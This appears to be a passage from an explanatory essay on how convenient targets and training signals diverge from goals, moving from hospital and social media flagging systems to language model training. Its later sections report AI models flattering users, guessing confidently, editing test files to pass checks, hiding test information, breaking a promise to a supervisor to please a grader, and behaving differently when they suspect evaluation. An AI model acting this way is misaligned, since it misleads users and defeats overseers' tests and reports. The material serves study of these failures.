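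The researchers measured ten main outcomes, including feelings about the other party, well-being, news knowledge, support for political violence and time on each platform. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for violence.

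Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. It rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking was not the best available even for keeping these people on the site. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might see larger effects. People who post would probably also adapt to the new ranking, which would make the predictions performative.

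An earlier experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found no such change in attitudes. During the 2020 election, Facebook cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers measured changed detectably. Reducing the divisive content people see may do little to change their views, even if they would rather not see it.

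In the 2024 experiment, adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but also lowered users' ratings of their experience by 0.068. A company that ranked posts by user satisfaction would probably have rejected this change. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation almost as much, with no significant fall in users' ratings.

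## When a prediction should be built around the action

A predictive system can fail by taking no account of the action, as well as by favoring flags that people readily act on. Even an accurate forecast has no practical value if people would do the same thing whatever it predicted. An education researcher quoted in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better."

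The people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator. A model will correctly predict high medical costs, but a phone call from a care coordinator can't help that patient yet. The same call might prevent a crisis for someone at moderate risk who has just started taking insulin.

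An accurate forecast can lead to the wrong decision. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

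*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses notation that separates these cases. *Y*(0) is a person's outcome without the intervention, *Y*(1) is the outcome with it, and *X* is what the deployer knows about the person. Ranking by risk uses E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average outcome without the intervention among people with the same *X*. Ranking by benefit uses E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], the average difference the intervention makes for those people. Like the pneumonia model, many real systems instead predict E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome in records where some people got the intervention and others didn't.

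### What a perfect forecast is worth

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* includes a small model in which better prediction leads to worse decisions. Suppose a student will return to college next year only if she has enough time to study and has mastered the maths she needs. Each condition fails with probability 0.25. Financial aid would give her the time, and tutoring would teach her the maths. Each costs 0.3, on a scale where a student's return is worth 1.

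The model makes several assumptions:

- The two conditions are independent.
- The college knows how they determine the outcome.
- It can measure only one thing about each student, and the measurement is always right.
- It can fix at most one condition per student, and the fix always works.

Of 16 students, we would expect nine to have no problem, three to lack only time, three to lack only maths and one to lack both. With no information, the college would do nothing, because giving aid to all 16 would cost 4.8 and bring back only three.

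Now suppose the college knows exactly which seven students will drop out, but not why. If it gives all seven financial aid, the three who lack only time will return. The college gains 3 and spends 2.1, which leaves 0.9, or about 0.056 per student. The table compares this with two other things the college could measure.

| What the college knows | Students it helps | Students who return as a result | Net value per student | Accuracy in predicting who returns |
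|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will drop out | 7 | 3 | 0.056 | 100% |
| Who lacks time | 4 | 3 | 0.113 | 81% |
| Who lacks time and nothing else | 3 | 3 | 0.131 | 75% |

Ranking the three measurements by usefulness reverses their ranking by accuracy. The college brings back the same three students whichever measurement it uses, and the only difference is how much help it wastes on others.

In general, let *p* be the chance that a condition fails, *q* = 1 − *p*, and *c* the cost of fixing it. The three values are then

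outcome: max(0, *pq* − (1 − *q*²)*c*)

one condition: max(0, *pq* − *pc*) + max(0, *pq* − *qc*)

sole obstacle: *pq*(1 − *c*) + max(0, *pq* − (1 − *pq*)*c*).

The second term in the last two formulas is the value of also helping the remaining students with the other condition. With *p* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3, that term is zero because the extra help would cost more than it gains. Since *pq* is 0.1875, the formulas give 0.05625, 0.1125 and 0.13125. If help cost more than about 0.43, a perfect forecast of who will drop out would be worth nothing, while knowing the sole obstacle has some value at any cost below 1.

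The paper proves more generally that, when a yes-or-no outcome depends on any number of yes-or-no conditions, predicting the outcome is the best single measurement only if one action would produce a good outcome for everyone, whatever their problem. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is a rare example of a real measurement that identifies the right action, because a doctor who sees it knows what to treat. A cough is less useful for choosing a treatment because it could have many causes.

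Forecasts can still be useful. If the college knew who will drop out and who lacks time, it could give aid to the four who lack time and tutoring to the other three. Six students would return, and the net value would be 0.244 per student. Knowing both conditions would be worth only slightly more, 0.263. A college that already has a dropout forecast might do well to keep it and add a question about working hours. The model also treats every measurement as equally easy to get, but colleges already record who drops out and often don't record why.

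### Customers who are about to leave

To rank people by how much help would benefit them, a deployer needs to compare similar people who did and didn't get it, ideally in a randomised trial. Companies can run such trials easily, and some of the first evidence came from marketing.

Companies often predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them special offers. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in field experiments with over 14,000 customers (Harvard Business Review, *Research*, 2021). The American Marketing Association (2019) says the paper compares customers' risk of leaving with "lift", the chance that an offer will succeed in keeping them. Choosing customers by their predicted risk did considerably worse than choosing them by the estimated effect of the offer, according to *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023).

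Knowledge at Wharton reports on another paper by Ascarza and two colleagues, in which campaigns that recommended new price plans frequently backfired. If an offer prompts some customers to leave, a more accurate list of the highest-risk customers won't fix the problem.

### Blood pressure

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, reanalysed two randomised trials with 10,672 participants. The trials assigned people to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. The researchers used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides people into groups with similar characteristics and compares treated and untreated people within each group.

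They then compared two rules for choosing whom to treat intensively. The high-risk rule selected people with a blood pressure of at least 130, and the high-benefit rule selected people the forest predicted would benefit. Intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points in the first group and 9.36 in the second. Inoue told UCLA that a substantial number of people without high blood pressure benefited.

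The second figure, a fall of 9.36 points, looks too large to take at face value. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) says that intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 25% in one of the trials. At that rate, a fall of 9.36 points would require a starting risk of about 37%. The high-benefit group could have responded unusually well, but the figure may also be an overestimate, since choosing people with high estimated benefit tends to pick out those whose benefit was overestimated. Both figures are also averages per person treated, so they don't show which rule would prevent more disease in total. No doctor in these trials chose patients by predicted benefit, so that rule still needs to be tested in a trial.

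### Student aid reminders

Athey and colleagues avoided one of these problems by testing each targeting rule on students whose data they had not used to build it. They studied two randomised trials at community colleges in New York, with more than 53,000 students in total. American students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. The colleges sent some students extra texts and emails before the priority deadline. The share who applied by then rose from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

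The researchers used the 2017 data from about 25,000 students to ask what would have happened if the colleges had been able to remind only half of them. Reminding a random half would have achieved 50% of the possible gain.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Students with the largest effects estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
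| Students chosen by a model combining risk and effect | About 75% |

Ranking students by risk did worse than choosing them at random. A text message probably can't do much for a student who is far from applying, but it can help one who plans to apply but might forget. Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked well, although nobody could have been sure of that before the trial.

The best rule combined a prediction with an estimate from the trial. It first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is fairly easy to learn from the students who didn't get one. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the trial is needed only to estimate that factor. If a reminder raises the odds by half, Mr. R's chance of applying would go from 10% to about 14%, Ms. S's from 50% to 60%, and Mr. T's from 90% to 93%. The rule therefore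 reminds students like Ms. S first.

The causal forest has to estimate a separate effect for each kind of student, and those estimates were noisy even with this many students. The forest did best in simulations where students' responses varied much more. The mix is therefore a good choice when effects differ only moderately or the trial is small, but not in general.

Athey and colleagues note that these reminders are cheap and did no apparent harm, so a college could send them to everyone. Choosing carefully who gets help matters more when the help is expensive.

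### Reordering a list of high-risk patients

Sheth and colleagues tested another mix of risk and expected benefit in such a service. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for teams that help patients with medicines, appointments and problems such as lack of food. The study covered 9,266 patients in Washington State, all in the top 30% by predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From September 2024, one group of clinics ranked these patients by expected benefit and the other kept ranking them by risk. Staff didn't know which method had produced their lists.

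Only 20.4% of patients in the top third of the benefit ranking were also in the top third of the risk ranking. People with newer diagnoses, denied prescriptions or a recent loss of access to food tended to rank higher for benefit, while those with several chronic conditions and many past hospital visits tended to rank higher for risk.

Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a fall of about half from 187.5. But the clinics were not assigned at random, and the teams reached only 31% of patients. Visits among those patients fell by 208.4 per 1,000 patient-months, which would account for a fall of only about 64 across all patients. The rest would have to come from patients the teams never reached, so something else probably differed between the clinics. A general fall in hospital use is less likely, because the researchers found no similar change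 among lower-risk patients. Four of the five authors work for the company that provides the service, which earns money when visits fall.

Even a good estimate of benefit helps only if someone uses it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that showed caseworkers which job programme was estimated to help each unemployed person most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The calculation can therefore legitimately include how readily staff respond, as in the invented hospital, where ranking by risk alone missed many cases that staff could have reached.

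### Training on the cost of the decision

The methods so far change what a model predicts. Decision-focused learning changes how developers measure its errors during training. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose judging a prediction by the cost of the decision it leads to. Their loss is

loss = *c* · *w*(*ĉ*) − *z*(*c*),

where *c* stands for the true costs and *ĉ* for the predicted ones. *w*(*ĉ*) is the decision that looks best according to the prediction, and *z*(*c*) is the lowest cost anyone could have achieved.

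Suppose a driver has to choose between two roads.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Driver's choice | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 30 min | 40 min | | |
| Forecast A | 36 min | 35 min | Road 2 | 10 min |
| Forecast B | 90 min | 200 min | Road 1 | 0 min |

Ordinary training favors Forecast A because it is wrong by only 5 or 6 minutes, even though it sends the driver down the slower road. Decision-focused training favors Forecast B, which is absurd but leads to the right choice.

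Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same effect with 20 invented data points and a straight line predicting each road's cost. Lines fitted in the ordinary way follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, which leads to the wrong road for some of the points. The decision-focused lines fit the data very poorly, but because they cross in the right place, they lead to the right road for every point.

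This loss is hard to train on directly because most small changes to a forecast leave the decision the same, while a few change it abruptly. The researchers therefore use a smoother substitute that is never lower than the true loss. They prove that if the distribution of costs is fully known, minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss under mild conditions, including that the distribution is symmetric around its average. In their route-finding simulations, the method helped most when the model was too simple for the data. A linear model trained this way beat a random forest when the true relationship was far from linear.

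Building a prediction around the action is useful when a model can't be accurate everywhere. If a ward can review only ten patients, the decision depends on who makes the top ten, and it doesn't matter whether the model gives the fiftieth patient a risk of 1% or 8%. But it would matter to a doctor who used that score to decide whether to send the patient home.

The forecasts can also fail when the options change. If Road 1 closes, the driver has to decide whether to take Road 2 at all. Forecast B puts that 40-minute drive at 200 minutes, so the driver may stay home. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining their loss with ordinary prediction error to avoid such strange forecasts, and a deployer who expects to add new actions later has good reason to do so.

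A decision-focused model minimises whatever loss its developers define. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a loss based on how much profit a retention offer adds after its cost, which led to more profitable campaigns in two field experiments. That loss is right for a company whose goal is profit. If a hospital based the loss mainly on how much alerts annoyed its doctors, the same method would favour the alerts that annoyed them least.

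### Which benefit, and from which actions

Whether building a prediction around the action counts as objective drift depends partly on whether the deployer measured benefit against the stated goal. A causal forest can estimate an action's effect on any recorded outcome, including one chosen for convenience. For example, a hospital could run a flawless randomised trial of what makes doctors accept alerts, and then flag the patients whose doctors respond best. It would be estimating the effect on doctors' behaviour rather than on patients.

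The choice of outcome can change who seems to benefit most. Inoue describes two analyses of an experiment that gave some low-income people in Oregon access to Medicaid. The insurance lowered blood pressure most among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. It reduced depression most among older people who already had extensive health problems. An agency with limited places would therefore enrol different people depending on which outcome it measured.

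Sheth and colleagues measured emergency visits and hospital stays, which is the right measure if the programme's stated goal is to reduce them. But if the goal is to support patients with the most complex illnesses, the new ranking may have moved the programme away from that goal, no matter how many visits it prevented. Whether a tax agency should rank tax filings by return on cost also depends on its stated goal.

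Ranking by risk can also be right. Liu and colleagues note that helping the neediest people first may match common ideas of what people deserve, even if others would gain more. They ask institutions to state that choice openly and examine its tradeoffs. A housing agency that has promised to put the most vulnerable people first would break that promise if it quietly began prioritizing those who are easiest to help.

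The other part of the test is who chose the list of possible actions. If the list contains only text messages, sending Mr. R a reminder looks like a poor use of one. But if the list also included half an hour with an adviser, and that would raise his chance of applying for aid by 30 percentage points and Ms. S's by only 15, he would come first. Athey and colleagues suggest using low estimated effects to find the people who need a different kind of help.

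The same name can also refer to different actions. Liu and colleagues discuss supervised release, which lets people await trial outside jail under certain conditions. In Cook County, Illinois, it means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Closer surveillance may lead officials to record more violations, so a person who would do well under one programme could do badly under the other. An estimate of who benefits from "supervised release" in Queens may therefore be wrong in Cook County.

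If managers keep an action off the list because it is expensive or awkward, that choice affects the flags before anyone trains a model, and accurate estimates of benefit won't reveal it. On a ward where the only listed response is a routine check, a model that estimated benefit perfectly would rank Mr. B near the bottom, although a specialist could help him a great deal. A deployer can check for this by trying an excluded action on a small random group, including people for whom nothing on the list seems to work.

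## Training signals for language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, also have to choose which outcome to measure when they score answers. Language models write text rather than pick out cases, so they don't flag anything in the strict sense. But developers train them by rewarding some answers over others, and some kinds of reward are much easier to collect.

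Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on good example answers and then using reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

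### How an answer gets its score

| Signal | Why it is easy to collect | What the developer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Users give them for nothing, with one click | Whether the answer helped |
| Comparisons between two answers | Choosing takes less effort than writing or grading an answer | Which answer is better |
| Automatic checks, such as software tests | A computer can run them millions of times | Whether the solution does what the user needs |

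A comparison doesn't produce a score by itself, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to supply one. The standard method assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. If three in four raters prefer A, its score has to be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the share of raters who chose A matters. The result is the same whether they chose it because it was correct or because it flattered them.

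### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that, in human comparisons of the kind developers use for training, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The assistants they tested are long out of date, but the finding about raters may well still hold.

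In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading test and 18% on a programming test. More time might have narrowed the gap between how convincing the answers were and how accurate they were, but raters' time is expensive.

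Newer models still have the problem, at least on some subjects. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. One possible reason is that the model has little to check the user's account against, since someone asking about a quarrel with a partner, for example, gives only one side of it.

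### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's reward signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, much like the predictions that social media companies add up to rank posts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

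In an invented example, Ms. U asks whether to put her savings into an untested business. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the honest answer leads until *w* reaches about 0.29. If three separate changes each shift a tenth of the total weight to user ratings, together they put the flattering answer ahead, though no single change would.

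OpenAI also relied partly on user reactions in deciding to launch the update. It tried the update on a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up ratings and how much they used it. The results were good, as were those of the company's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call". Since thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training and the test, the test was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things.

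OpenAI described this as an early assessment and didn't say how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Recommender companies have tried the same remedy, and long-term satisfaction is no easier to measure for a chatbot. OpenAI also promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if user tests looked good.

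### Marks for guessing

Users and raters can reward flattery without meaning to, and exam-style marking can similarly reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

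Some hallucinations start in pretraining, before the model is trained with rewards. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the data well, which pretraining encourages. A model that always declined to answer would make no such errors, but it would predict text poorly.

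Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and a wrong answer loses none, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to train a model to decline.

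They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. Answering then earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Doctors' treatment thresholds, such as the 10% one for ovarian tumours, follow the same formula.

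Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 96% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 20, and it can distinguish the three groups. The table shows its expected results under three policies.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |
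| When over 50% sure | 66 | 14 | 20 | 66 | 52 | 24 |
| When over 75% sure | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 42 |

The best policy for a model depends on the marking scheme, even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust to it. If the threshold were unstated, developers would be left arguing about how cautious a good model should be. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside nine that reward guessing.

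Right-or-wrong marking is still appropriate for some tasks. A programmer who will test a suggested fix anyway loses a few minutes to a wrong guess and saves hours with a right one. This marking also takes little effort and makes models easy to compare. A fair penalty for a wrong answer would depend on the harm it does, which varies between users.

The argument shows what the marking rewards, but not how much of models' guessing comes from the marking. Kalai and colleagues reprint one suggestive result, in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning changes many things at once, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the marking.

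### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that does penalise wrong answers but doesn't penalise declining to answer. A score of zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring matches the one-point penalty in the table.

The firm also calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't get right. For the three policies in the table, the rates would be 100%, 41% and 4%. The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

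| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

A leading model can therefore decline most of the questions it would get wrong. It is unclear from the figures why the models differ so much. The developers may grade answers differently in training, but the models also differ in data, instructions and probably much else.

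A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate reported by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. High-scoring models can also guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, one point below the best model. If all the other answers it gave were wrong, it got 24% of the questions wrong and declined 9%, a hallucination rate of about 73%.

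Scores have risen since the test began. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, with a top score of 13. The best score in September 2026 was 44. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so later results aren't comparable with earlier ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

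Many newer models also learn from tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. This avoids relying on human raters, who tend to favor flattering answers, but the tests can cover only a few examples. If a developer asks for a program that sorts any list, but the developer tests it on only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those three will pass.

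*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research trained on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned the shortcut of editing the test files. Redwood made these models for research, so they are evidence that the problem can arise, but not of how common it is.

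Released models take shortcuts too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a group that tests AI models. In its early submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tried with the same setup. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models "routinely" take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the test cases.

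### A poor reward or a different lesson

When a model edits the tests, the fault is in the reward, which is given for passing the tests rather than for solving the problem. A model can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward didn't distinguish seeking the coin from running to the right, and the agent learned to run to the right.

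Flagging systems can make this kind of mistake too. One model seemed good at detecting pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Fixing either case requires different training data, not a better reward or target. The agent needs levels with the coin in other places, and the X-ray model needs data in which the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis.

A habit can spread even when the reward is right and the model is learning the right thing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies a toy model in which the reward depends only on the quality of an answer, but a separate trait is correlated with quality. Training makes the trait more common if the correlation is positive and rarer if it is negative. The trait can't spread if no answer has it at the start.

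The paper predicts these changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait)/average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Only correct answers earn a reward. If the next version produces each kind of answer in proportion to the rewards it earned, the share of confident answers rises by the covariance between confidence and reward (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.025) divided by the average reward (0.55), or about 4.5 percentage points. A perfectly accurate grader could therefore make a model sound more confident, including when it is wrong.

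### Which side later versions of o3 took

A model might learn to aim at satisfying its grader, the process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model would follow the preferences of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to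 imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the style its grader was said to prefer, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. They also needed two parties who disagreed, because when the documents mentioned only one party's preference, the models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it.

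The team tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding task sets, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed much less, so later versions weren't just more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

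Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
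|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this experiment, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word far more often, even though they also said the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task. Its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed, gave similar results.

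Redwood's two test-editing models also tended to shift towards the grader's preference. In one comparison of coding styles, training on editable tests raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Rewarding a specific shortcut therefore seems to have taught both models to please the grader more broadly, though to very different degrees.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested were not the product OpenAI released. The documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo may lack the tendency, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues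 had warned that a null result would be ambiguous in this way, since they needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably.

### Why varied training might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

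Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each such trick can be rewarded only ten times. Working out what the grader checks may be useful in all 10,000 rounds either way, so variety favors that strategy over task-specific tricks.

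An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare strategy of reasoning about reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. The required variety roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the strategy's starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

The remedy for the coin problem, putting coins in different places, teaches the agent that running right isn't always rewarded. But no arrangement of coins would penalise an agent that had learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues argue that the same is true of language models, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards gets the maximum reward, which leaves training nothing to correct.

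Doing what the user intends, like seeking reward, works across many tasks as long as graders reward it, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself determine which strategy a model learns. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the outcome as depending on which patterns of reasoning earn reward and how likely each pattern was to begin with. On that view, developers should pay most attention to tasks where the grader and the user disagree, such as coding tasks with tests the model can edit, because reward-seeking earns more there.

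### How far the comparison with flagging systems goes

The account of flagging systems also explains sycophancy and guessing in language models fairly well. A thumbs-up, like an accepted alert, is quick to collect and reflects more than one motive. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" has a target mismatch, like a hospital programme that predicts cost when its purpose is to find need. OpenAI's trial with a few users had the same weakness as a social media company's two-week experiment. These pressures can affect a model that has no information about its grader, because training makes flattering answers more common if they earn more reward.

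A reward-seeking language model can anticipate how it will be graded, whereas a risk score has no model of its grader. If St. Michael's Hospital announced that it would judge CHARTwatch by its acceptance rate, the next patient's score would not change, because the announcement is not part of the calculation. The flags would change only if someone retrained the model or altered its rules. People around a flagging system can anticipate how others will judge it, as when a vendor sends more alerts to doctors who accept everything. In the o3 experiment, documents about the grader changed the language model's own behaviour, although the researchers gave it no new rewards.

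Random audits are one of the best checks on flagging systems, but they are weaker for language models, which might behave differently when someone is checking them. A model that scores tax returns can't do this, which is partly why random tax audits work. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Randomly sampling ordinary conversations avoids some of this problem, but a model may also misjudge when someone is grading it.

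Monitoring a model's internal activity may help detect grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, in which such a monitor found signs of this awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Language models also differ from flagging systems because they write the answers that people judge, while flagging systems only select among existing cases. A hospital system can flag Mr. C because his alert is easy to accept, but it can't make him look sicker than he is. Wen and colleagues found that a language model can make a wrong answer more persuasive to raters with limited time.

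### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a convenient training signal can be very close to the goal. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. It is fast and needs no human rater, so developers can use its result as a reward. If the goal is a correct proof of a stated theorem, a model optimized only to pass this check would still have to produce one. Software tests do not give the same guarantee, because a sorting program can pass on three lists and fail on a fourth, whereas a proof that a program sorts correctly covers every list.

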